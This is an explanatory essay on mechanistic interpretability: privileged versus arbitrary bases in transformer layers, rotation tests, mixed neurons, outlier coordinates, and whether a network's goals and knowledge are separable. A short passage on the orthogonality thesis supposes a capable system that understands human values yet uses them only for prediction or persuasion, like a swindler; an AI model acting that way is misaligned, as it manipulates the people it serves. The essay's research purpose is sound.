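# Privileged and non-privileged bases, and why mixed neurons do not show whether a network's goals and knowledge are separable

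## Neurons, directions and the question of separate goals

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that a training process has adjusted, called weights, and only a little on rules that a programmer wrote. When the network runs, it produces further numbers, called activations, which differ from input to input. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by studying its weights and activations. Some early work in the field looked at one unit, or neuron, at a time, on the assumption that a neuron can stand for one recognisable thing. But many neurons can respond strongly to several things with no obvious connection. Whether this means that the network's goals and knowledge are also mixed, so that nobody could change one without disturbing the other, depends on how the network holds information.

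### From text to vectors

The dominant design for language models is the transformer. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe what happens next as a running sum. Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position alone. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps:

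h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it, so after twenty layers it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of twenty attention blocks and twenty MLPs. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

The MLP itself has three stages:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector into a longer one. The function σ, an elementwise nonlinearity, then acts on each number in the longer vector separately; a common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. W₂ projects the result back to the width of the residual stream. The numbers in the middle, each with its own nonlinearity, are the neurons. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta on which much of this research relies, has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 layers. (It uses a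 gated variant, in which a neuron's value is the product of two numbers, only one of which goes through σ.)

Some papers also use "neuron" for an individual number in the residual stream. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) typically reserve the word for axes that something in the architecture, such as an activation function, singles out. They call a set of such axes a privileged basis. The narrower usage is safer because finding a mixed neuron is different from finding a mixed number in the residual stream.

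### A property as a direction

A layer's activation space contains all the vectors the layer can produce, and one input at one token position gives one point in it. Describing that point requires a set of axes, called a basis. The native basis has one axis for each stored number, and those numbers are the point's coordinates. A property of the text need not line up with any one of these axes. Elhage and colleagues cite a well-known example from word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen". Gender here corresponds to a direction, which can involve many coordinates at once. A feature direction is a direction along which the network represents a single property. One measures how strongly the property is present by projecting the activation onto that direction, which means multiplying the two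 vectors number by number and adding up the products.

Suppose a network's activations have two coordinates, and it represents "this is Korean" along (0.6, 0.8) and "this is a citation" along (0.8, −0.6). A Korean sentence then produces the activation (0.6, 0.8) and a citation produces (0.8, −0.6). The first coordinate is high for both, so it does not separate them clearly on its own. But projecting the two activations onto the Korean direction gives 1 and 0, because the two directions are perpendicular. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions can turn neurons into mixed ones while the directions stay perpendicular.

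It is unclear how well real networks fit this picture. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak hypothesis that directions describe some concepts in a network, but substantial evidence against the strong hypothesis that directions are the best description of every concept. They add that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures behind refusal. A claim to have found a model's goal as a direction therefore needs its own evidence.

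### Neurons that respond to several things

A polysemantic neuron, or mixed neuron, is one that responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. It responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which two distinct concepts must each produce a large activation, and changing those activations must also alter the behaviour that goes with both concepts. The second condition is sensible because a neuron might become active on Korean text without the rest of the network using that activation.

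Mixing is common, though how common depends on how one counts. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to examine the texts that most strongly activate a neuron, break the explanation into small conditions and group the conditions by meaning. They found an average of about 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B that they sampled, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These figures count distinct descriptions, which can still be related. For example, one neuron in the paper splits into "contextual causation" and "prepositional usage", which are more closely related than citations and Korean text.

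Mixed neurons can still be useful units of explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B makes a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). Roughly a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control this behaviour. About two hundred reproduced it almost perfectly on their own, and removing them almost abolished it.

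In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched the same model for small groups of neurons that work together across many texts. One group of six promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Setting those six to zero changed the model's predictions drastically, with a median KL divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions) of 4.99. The researchers then kept the six, along with four neurons that each rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all texts, and switched off the other 86,000 or so in the same layers, which gave a median divergence of 0.053.

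So far, such groups of up to 128 neurons have accounted for the contribution of even one layer on only 10.3% of new texts. Shilov and colleagues also cite Nick Cammarata's 2026 proposal that much apparent mixing comes from neurons generalising across patterns that are in fact related. A great many neurons are therefore mixed, but "neurons are mixed" is a poor summary of what neurons do.

### The inference

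The reasoning from mixed neurons to inseparable goals has three steps:

1. Individual neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated content.
2. The network stores its goals and its knowledge in those neurons.
3. Therefore its goals and its knowledge are not separable.

The second step is imprecise. A neuron's activation lasts only while the network is processing an input, whereas knowledge persists between inputs, so anything the network stores permanently must be in its weights. A more accurate version would be something like "the weights into and out of those neurons carry both". Even then, the conclusion depends on the unstated premise that two functions with shared parts cannot vary independently.

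Philosophers made a similar argument decades before transformers. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a network with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge sixteen statements such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have legs". They observed that any given weight or hidden unit helps to encode many of the statements. They concluded that no part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur, and that it makes no sense to ask whether that belief played a role in a particular answer. Everyday psychology assumes that such questions do make sense and that beliefs can be lost one at a time, as when a man wakes from a nap having forgotten only where the car keys are. Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like their network, then beliefs as ordinarily conceived do not exist.

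Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, calls this the most widely debated argument of its type. It concerns single beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues say that it extends to desires and other attitudes, but they do not contrast goals as a whole with knowledge as a whole. Still, its crucial step is the same inference from shared units to the absence of separate functions. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attacked that inference with what they present as a concrete counterexample, in which the units that encode one representation can be causally active without every other representation on the same units being active too.

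One can also reach the third step without mentioning neurons. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge (2023) points to model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns directly which actions or situations are good, without using a planner. Such a system has no separate part that holds its goal, and what it learned under one reward may work poorly under another. This argument depends on what the system computes, so it would apply even if no neuron were mixed.

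### What separability means

A system's goals and knowledge are functionally separable if we can change its goal while its knowledge stays intact and serves the new goal, and can change its knowledge while its goal stays the same. They are separable in a driver who has a map and a destination. She can use the same map to reach a new destination, and if she learns that a bridge has closed, she can find another route to the original one. A driver who has only memorised "left, second right, left again" lacks this separability. Her directions contain facts about the roads and a destination, but no change to the directions would alter the destination and leave the facts available for a new trip. Real systems can fall anywhere between these two drivers.

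Three other properties are easy to mistake for this one, most naturally physical separation. Ramsey and colleagues discuss an objection based on a word processor, which may scatter the parts of one sentence over many memory addresses. The sentence would be hard to locate by looking at the addresses, but someone who understood the system could still erase it and leave the others untouched. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden code of this sort in their network would seriously undermine their argument, though they think it is up to the critic to show that such a code is likely. Things that are far apart can also depend on each other. An encrypted letter and its key can be on different continents, and changing the key still makes the letter unreadable.

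Perpendicular feature directions are better evidence of separability, but they do not establish it either. Moving the activation along one of two perpendicular directions leaves its projection onto the other unchanged in that layer, but later layers can still combine the two features. For example, a later neuron might compute ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the strengths of the two features and each is either 0 or 1. This neuron is active only when both features are present, so switching off a also removes any effect b had through that neuron.

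Researchers often test for a variable by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Barez and colleagues stress, does not in general show that the network uses it. Failure is no more conclusive. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then training a classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifier failed, and the paper concludes that "goals are not directly encoded". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one kind of readout applied to one kind of input. The experiment also included no attempt to change what a network pursued, which would be needed to test whether its goals can be separated from its knowledge.

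### Knowing what people value

Another difficulty is that a probe for a language model's goals may instead find its knowledge of human goals. A model that predicts human writing well has to represent a good deal about what people want, and a probe may detect that information easily. But a model could know what people want without having the same goals, just as a swindler can know what his victims care about without caring about it himself. This is also why it matters whether a model's goals and knowledge are separable.

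In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky gives the general form of this worry, which is that there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents that pursue any kind of goal. He imagines an alien who credibly offers humans a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, whatever they thought of paperclips before. By the same reasoning, a system could understand human values in detail and treat them as facts about its surroundings, useful for prediction or persuasion.

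The thesis is about which agents are possible, so it leaves open whether a particular trained network's goal could be replaced. If the network's goals and knowledge are separable, developers might be able to correct a bad goal without destroying what makes the system useful, but someone else might install a bad goal in a capable system just as easily. If they are not separable, correcting the goal could make the system less capable, and teaching it new facts could change what it pursues.

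To test whether a real network's goals and knowledge are separable, a researcher first has to identify the space in which the mixing appears, because the axes of an MLP's hidden layer are privileged in a way that those of the residual stream may not be. The next step is to measure whether the trained model's coordinates carry more meaning than random directions. If they do and are still mixed, the mixing needs an explanation, and superposition, the packing of more features into a space than it has dimensions, is only one candidate. The last step is to test separability by intervening on the network. The researcher changes the goal and checks whether the network keeps its knowledge and uses it for the new goal, then changes the knowledge and checks whether the goal stays the same.

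## How to tell whether a layer's coordinates are arbitrary

Suppose a researcher finds that the 300th number in some layer is high on both Korean text and academic citations. How she should interpret this depends on whether the 300th number has any special status in that layer. In some parts of a transformer it has none, because one could rewrite the model so that this number tracks something else without changing the model's output on any text. In other parts, no such rewriting is possible.

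### The rotation test

The way to find out is to rotate the space and check whether the neighbouring weights can absorb the rotation. A rotation here is any change of axes that keeps all lengths and angles (mirror images count too). Its matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix that changes nothing, so Rᵀ undoes whatever R does. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start from the simplest case, a network that multiplies its input by two matrices with nothing in between:

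f(x) = W₂W₁x = (W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁)x

If we replace W₁ by RW₁ and W₂ by W₂Rᵀ, where R is a rotation matrix, the vector in the middle rotates and the output stays the same. This works for every R, so we could make the first coordinate track any direction we like, which means the axes of this middle space are arbitrary. In a layer where adjusting the neighbouring weights can't cancel every rotation, the computation depends on where the axes are.

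A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other directions. The idea goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which defines a basis as privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to line up with the coordinates. The paper argues that in a transformer only the tokens, the attention patterns and the MLP activations have such a basis, and that it makes little sense to look for "neurons" in the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, uses word embeddings to illustrate a non-privileged basis. Applying a random invertible matrix M to the embeddings and its inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that follow gives an identical model with completely different coordinates.

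The rotation test covers only the architecture. Training can still favour particular axes in a space where the architecture favours none. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) suspect that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, does this in the residual stream, where a few coordinates take unusually large values. So if a space passes the test, the model could have used other axes equally well, but its actual axes may still differ from randomly chosen ones.

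### Rotating the residual stream

Two kinds of matrix read from or write to the residual stream. Reading matrices multiply the stream's vector h to compute values inside a block, such as the inputs to an MLP's neurons. Writing matrices convert a block's results into a vector that is added to the stream. The embedding, which supplies each token's starting vector, counts as a writing matrix. The unembedding, which converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token, counts as a reading matrix.

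Leave out normalisation for the moment and take any rotation R. Replace every reading matrix W by WRᵀ and every writing matrix W by RW, and multiply by R any constant vector that a block adds to the stream. The new model then runs as follows:

1. The embedding produces Rh where it used to produce h.
2. Each block reads (WRᵀ)(Rh) = W(RᵀR)h = Wh. These are the same numbers as before, so everything inside the block stays the same, including the effect of any nonlinearity.
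3. If u is the vector inside the block just before writing, the block used to write Wu and now writes RWu.
4. The stream adds this to what it already holds, and Rh + RWu = R(h + Wu). The next block therefore receives a rotated version of its old input, and steps 2 to 4 repeat up the stack.
5. The unembedding computes (WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh, so every score is what it was.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this as a theorem for transformers with a common kind of normalisation and use it to shrink models. They rotate the stream so that its least active directions fall on coordinates of their own, then delete those coordinates. In this way they removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B, an older open model from Meta, and kept 99% of its performance on tasks it had not been specially trained for. (The deletion does change the model slightly. The rotation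 doesn't.)

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also applied random rotations to a trained model with 200 million parameters, to see whether rounding errors would spoil the equivalence in practice. The model's average prediction error was about 3.02, and the rotations changed it by far less than the differences between training runs with different random starting weights. If someone had described what each of the 1,280 coordinates in the model's residual stream responds to, a single random rotation would have made every description wrong without changing what the model knows or does. A mixed coordinate in the residual stream is therefore weak evidence about how the model works, and even weaker evidence about its goals.

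Step 4 is also the reason every layer must share the same R. Suppose the stream arrives with rotation R, but a block writes its result with a different rotation S. The sum is Rh + SWu, which is generally not a rotated copy of h + Wu, so the next block cannot recover its old input. In a plain chain of layers, each gap between layers could have its own rotation, but a transformer's skip connections carry h past each block unchanged and add it to the block's output, so every gap needs the same rotation. *TopK-Guided* (2026) considers rotating just one layer. The layer before it must then supply a rotated input, which requires a compensating change there, and so on through the network. These changes can be made consistent only because the additions are linear and the normalisation commutes with rotation.

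Some directions are meaningful even when the axes are arbitrary. The unembedding has one reading direction for each token in the vocabulary. A component of the residual stream along the direction for "Paris" raises the score of "Paris", and this remains true if we rotate the coordinates, because the direction rotates with the stream. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, calls these read-out directions a privileged set in an otherwise arbitrary space. They can't serve as a basis because there are too many of them: the model he studied has 50,257 in a 768-dimensional space.

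Oskin also inserted fixed random rotations partway through the network before training. Twenty-five runs with thirteen different rotations reached the same quality. Two ordinary models trained from different starting weights had matching read-out directions, but they represented concepts in frames no more alike than unrelated ones. These are small models, and the averages exclude runs that failed to train properly, including four of the nine that used the ordinary recipe. Still, the results fit the algebra, since the task did not determine which frame the middle layers used.

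### What a nonlinearity changes

The proof works because a rotation and its reverse cancel when nothing comes between them. In an MLP's hidden layer, an elementwise nonlinearity comes between them. An example is two ReLU neurons with inputs x = (1, −1) and a rotation of 45 degrees anticlockwise.

| Order | After the first operation | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, then apply ReLU | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
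| Apply ReLU, then rotate | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The results differ, so the rotation cannot pass through the ReLU and cancel on the other side. Two more inputs show that no change to the next matrix can make up for this. Without the rotation, ReLU turns (−1, 0) into (0, 0) and (−1, 0.5) into (0, 0.5), so later layers can distinguish them. After the 45-degree rotation, both inputs have two negative coordinates, so ReLU turns both into (0, 0), and no choice of later weights can recover the difference.

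Brown and colleagues ran a more lenient version of this test, in which later layers could learn to compensate, on a small image classifier that was 92% accurate. They rotated the inputs to the first layer's nonlinearity by a random matrix, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, then did the same with the second layer, and so on. Even after retraining, accuracy fell by about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. The drop was smaller for the first few layers, so the effect of changing the basis evidently depends on where in the network it is changed.

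A few changes do survive in an MLP. One can reorder the neurons, provided that each takes its incoming and outgoing weights along. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) uses this as a sanity check, since a sound measurement should not depend on how the neurons are numbered. With ReLU one can also rescale a neuron, because for any positive c

ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x)

In a ReLU layer, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. This doesn't hold for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(2) is about 1.95, which is more than twice as much. In the gated MLPs of models such as Llama-3.1-8B, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers, only one of which passes through the nonlinearity. The other can be multiplied by any nonzero factor if the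 outgoing weights are divided by the same factor. A negative factor flips the sign of the neuron's value, so whether such a neuron goes up or down on Korean text is a convention.

None of these changes blends two neurons together. The neuron that responded to Korean text and citations still responds to both afterward, though its index, scale or sign may be different. In this sense, the axes of an MLP's hidden layer are privileged.

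The nonlinearity in an MLP keeps its hidden layer's coordinates from being arbitrary. In *AERO*, Jha and Reagen (2024) removed this nonlinearity from language models to make them more efficient to run on encrypted data. An MLP without a nonlinearity is two matrices in a row, so they multiplied them into one. This eliminated the hidden layer, leaving no hidden neurons to interpret.

### Space by space

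The same check works on the other spaces in a transformer. In the table, "head" means one of several attention units that run in parallel in a layer, and "rotary encoding" is a method that makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are.

| Space | Changes the neighbouring weights can absorb | Are the axes privileged? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, with normalisation | One rotation and one overall scale, shared by all layers | No |
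| Residual stream, without normalisation | One invertible map, shared by all layers | No |
| MLP hidden layer | Reordering the neurons, and with ReLU a positive rescaling of each | Yes |
| MLP output | The same as for the residual stream | No |
| Queries and keys, without rotary encoding | Any invertible map on a head's queries, with a matching one on its keys | No |
| Queries and keys, with rotary encoding | A rotation and a positive rescaling within each pair of coordinates | The pairs are, the axes within a pair are not |
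| Values | Any invertible map within each head | No |

The coordinates of the MLP output are arbitrary, though it is easy to mistake them for privileged ones because each is a weighted sum of neurons. W₂ produces the output after the nonlinearity, and the output goes straight into the residual stream, so it rotates with the stream. A researcher who says she studied "the MLP" may have studied either the neuron activations or the output, and the choice can change how simple the model looks.

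### Queries, keys and values

For each token position, an attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream. The score between two positions is qᵀk, the sum of the products of the coordinates of one position's query and the other's key. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to one, takes the weighted average of the values, and writes the result to the stream through an output matrix.

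Only the score matters, so we can change the query in any invertible way and change the key to match. If Λ is an invertible matrix, replacing q by Λq and k by (Λᵀ)⁻¹k gives

(Λq)ᵀ(Λᵀ)⁻¹k = qᵀΛᵀ(Λᵀ)⁻¹k = qᵀk

For example, a query (1, 2) and a key (3, 1) have a score of 5. If we double the first coordinate of the query and halve that of the key, we get (2, 2) and (1.5, 1). The score is still 5, but the lengths of the vectors and the angle between them have changed.

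This can matter in practice. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys, chosen by the angles between them. Two models that behave identically on every text can have different angles between their keys, so KeyDiff might discard different tokens in each. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but they argue that the angles cannot explain why, because the angles are not properties of the function the model computes. They suggest instead measuring how much the attention scores would change if one key replaced another, which is the same in both models.

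Rotary encoding takes away most of this freedom. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. If P(τ) stands for the combined turn between two tokens that are τ positions apart, the score becomes qᵀP(τ)k. Now suppose that we replace q by Λq and k by Λ′k. The score stays the same for all queries and keys only if

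ΛᵀP(τ)Λ′ = P(τ) for every distance τ

At τ = 0 there is no turn, so Λ′ must be (Λᵀ)⁻¹ as before. Substituting this into the equation shows that Λ′ must also commute with every turn P(τ), meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result. Stretching only one axis of a pair fails this condition because the result depends on whether the stretch or the turn comes first. Blending two pairs also fails because they turn at different speeds. The remaining options are to turn each pair by a fixed angle and scale both of its coordinates equally. Yao and colleagues prove that these are the only possibilities when all the speeds differ.

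A head of width 128 has 128² = 16,384 free numbers in Λ without rotary encoding, but only 128 with it (an angle and a scale for each of 64 pairs of coordinates). *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) adds that in many models several heads share the same keys, so these heads can't change independently. By its formulas, a layer with 32 such heads would go from 524,288 free numbers to 1,024 if it used rotary encoding and its heads shared keys in eight groups.

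*GaugeRoPE* (2026) shows how to fold a rotation of each pair of coordinates into a trained model's query and key weights before running it, without changing its attention. So with rotary encoding, it makes sense to ask what a particular pair of coordinates does in a head, but not what either coordinate in the pair does. Researchers can also avoid the problem by using quantities that don't depend on the axes. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses such a quantity to characterise heads without running the model on any text.

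Values are simpler because a head multiplies each value vector as a whole by one attention weight. Multiplying all the values by an invertible matrix M therefore multiplies their average by M too, and the output matrix can absorb M⁻¹. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) does this with rotations in Llama-2 so that its activations take up less memory. The rotations it could and couldn't fold into the model's weights match the table. It folded in rotations of the residual stream and of the values inside each head. Mixing values from different heads required an extra operation each time the model runs, since each head averages with its own attention weights. It also needed extra operations to rotate the queries and keys, because of the rotary encoding, and the MLP's hidden layer, because of the nonlinearity.

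### Normalisation

Most transformers rescale the residual stream's vector before each block reads it, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. A common method is RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

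Here d is the number of coordinates and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The division does not privilege any basis, because RMS(h) depends only on the length of h. A rotation preserves that length, so rotating and then dividing gives the same result as dividing and then rotating.

RMSNorm's gains depend on the axes, so applying them before a rotation gives a different result from applying them after it. With gains (2, 1), the vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), and a 45-degree rotation takes that to (0.71, 2.12). If we rotate first, (1, 1) becomes (0, 1.41), and the gains leave it unchanged. This doesn't make the native basis privileged, because the vector is next multiplied by a reading matrix W, and W(g ⊙ n) = (W diag(g))n, where n is the vector after division and diag(g) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. We can therefore move the gains into the reading matrix, set them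 all to 1 and rotate freely. Ashkboos and colleagues do this in both *SliceGPT* and *QuaRot* before they rotate anything.

LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each of them. This turns (3, 1) into (1, −1) and (1, 1) into (0, 0). In general, it removes the vector's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the subtraction singles out this direction, so rotating a vector before LayerNorm can give a different result from rotating it afterwards. This is a very limited form of privilege, because the direction makes the same angle with every axis and so does not single out any one of them.

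*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al.) shows how to remove even LayerNorm's mean subtraction. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by a fixed matrix, which can be applied instead to everything that writes to the stream, including the embedding. The stream's average is then always zero, so LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm and the model's output does not change.

Without any normalisation, the proof above works for any invertible matrix M applied to the residual stream, because it used only the fact that Rᵀ undoes R. Each writing matrix W becomes MW, and each reading matrix W becomes WM⁻¹. This can change the angles between directions. In the earlier example, the network represents "this is Korean" along (0.6, 0.8) and "this is a citation" along (0.8, −0.6), which are perpendicular. If M doubles the first coordinate, Korean text produces (1.2, 0.8) and a citation produces (1.6, −0.6), and the angle between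 them is about 54 degrees.

The network has lost no information. A later layer that used to detect Korean by projecting onto (0.6, 0.8) now projects onto (0.3, 0.8), which still gives exactly 1 for Korean text and 0 for the citation. The network used to write and read Korean along the same direction, but the two directions now differ. Yao and colleagues warn about this difference because a probe's weights describe how to read a property, a steering vector describes what to add to produce it, and the two transform differently when the axes change.

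RMSNorm rules out such stretching because stretching changes the relative lengths of vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same length, but M makes one twice as long as the other, so RMSNorm then divides them by different amounts. No fixed matrix can correct for a factor that varies with the input. *DOTResize* (2025) therefore has to split a general invertible map into a rotation, which can pass through the normalisation, and a remainder, which is handled separately.

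This explains why papers seem to disagree about how freely one can change the coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* allows any invertible map because its example is a word embedding with only linear operations around it, while *SliceGPT* allows only rotations because its models normalise the residual stream. Jha and Reagen trained a version of GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, with no normalisation and with ReLU neurons, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was about 9% worse than the standard version's. In their model, two residual-stream directions can be perpendicular under one way of writing the weights and not under another that computes the same function. In a model with RMSNorm, whether they are perpendicular is a property of the function itself, although one should absorb the gains before comparing the directions that different blocks read.

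Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles in those weights are facts about that model. They add that anyone who wants to draw a broader conclusion from the angles needs to show that they stay the same across training runs, and that researchers rarely check this.

### A privileged basis does not guarantee clean neurons

The nonlinearity in an MLP gives features a reason to line up with neurons, but it does not force them to. Suppose k is 1 if a text is Korean and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if it contains a citation and 0 otherwise. Let two ReLU neurons compute

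n₁ = ReLU(k + c)

n₂ = ReLU(k − c + 1)

Both neurons depend on both features. But the numbers inside the brackets are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the next layer can recover k exactly as (n₁ + n₂ − 1)/2 and c as (n₁ − n₂ + 1)/2. There are as many neurons as features, so the mixing isn't due to a shortage of neurons. The axes are privileged because ReLU would act on them if the inputs were negative. These texts produce no negative inputs, and nothing pushes the features to line up with the axes.

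In a related study, Brown and colleagues compared pairs of trained image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched up the neurons as well as they could and measured how closely the matched neurons agreed. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely improved the match. For all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Although the architecture privileges the neurons' axes, it leaves much of what those axes represent undetermined.

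The choice of architecture can make features more likely to align with neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual nonlinearity with SoLU, in which large activations suppress small ones. SoLU leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size, so a feature keeps more of its size when it occupies one neuron than when it is spread over four. In blinded tests, people quickly formed a clear hypothesis about what a neuron responds to for 35% of neurons in ordinary models and 60% in SoLU models, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

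Some of the gain may also be illusory. SoLU alone made the models perform like ones 30 to 50% smaller, so the researchers added a normalisation step after it, which restored the performance. But that step also scales suppressed activations back up, and they found signs that this preserved features spread over many neurons, in activations too small to notice when looking at individual neurons.

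## How to measure whether coordinates carry meaning in a trained model

A trained model's coordinates may differ from randomly chosen directions even though we can rotate its residual stream without changing its output. Similarly, a street map is equally accurate with any direction at the top, but most maps have north there, and anyone who looked through a pile of them would notice.

To test whether training has favoured a model's native axes, researchers compute a statistic in those axes and again after a random rotation. The rotation changes only the axes, so any difference must come from them. The choice of statistic matters because the native axes can differ from random directions without carrying meaning.

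### Outlier coordinates

Tim Dettmers reported that some coordinates in the residual streams of large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues asked why these extreme values line up with individual coordinates. If a model represented a large feature along a random direction in a d-dimensional space, each coordinate would typically receive about 1/√d of the feature's size. With 1,280 coordinates that is about 1/36, so a feature of size 100 would add about 3 to a typical coordinate instead of adding 100 to a single one.

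They looked for outliers in their own 200-million-parameter model by running it on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each and counting the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280, and the outliers grew from the early layers to the late ones. Other thresholds gave similar results.

### Kurtosis

To avoid relying on a threshold, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values. For an activation vector with coordinates x₁, …, x_d and average μ, it is

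kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (mean of (xᵢ − μ)²)²

The fourth power gives extreme values great weight. The denominator cancels the overall scale, so doubling every coordinate leaves the kurtosis unchanged. If half of the coordinates are 1 and the other half are −1, the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. If 1,280 coordinates come from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, the kurtosis is about 3. Replacing one of them with 20 raises it to about 74.

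A random direction also has a kurtosis of about 3. Drawing each coordinate independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero, then scaling the vector to the desired length, gives a random direction. No direction is favored, because the distribution of these vectors is the same in every rotated set of axes. The coordinates of a random direction therefore behave like a sample from a normal distribution, for which the average fourth power is three times the square of the variance. An activation that combines many features, each along its own random direction, is a weighted sum of such vectors. Sums of independent normal variables are also normal, so the kurtosis is still about 3.

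The kurtosis of the 200-million-parameter model's activations was far above 3 in the native axes but almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation, so the native axes differ from random ones.

A kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, because features that line up with the axes could have normally distributed strengths. A high kurtosis also does not show whether the coordinates carry meaning. If one coordinate were 20 on every token of every text, the kurtosis would be high, but that coordinate would carry no information about the text.

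### Ruling out other causes

LayerNorm was one possible cause of the outliers, because its mean subtraction and its gains depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a model with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates, so the normalisation works the same way in any rotated basis. The model performed as well as one with LayerNorm, and its outliers were, if anything, slightly more extreme.

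Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding as another cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a very large one can lose some of the small one's digits. A model might therefore benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. To test this during training, the researchers built two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks that read from it or write to it.

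The first model used a single rotation R everywhere. Each block worked on Rᵀh instead of h, and the model multiplied the block's result by R before adding it to the running sum. The weights thus operated in one basis while the sum accumulated in another. If rounding in the sum caused the outliers, they should have appeared in the sum's basis. But the kurtosis there was almost exactly 3, while in the weights' basis the outliers were about as extreme as in an ordinary model.

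The other model used a different random rotation for every read and every write, so no two blocks shared a basis. The kurtosis of its residual stream was also about 3. Even in the bases in which its blocks computed, the outliers were small and mostly confined to the early layers. It seems that a single layer can produce only small outliers along its own axes, and that large ones arise when many layers add to the same coordinates.

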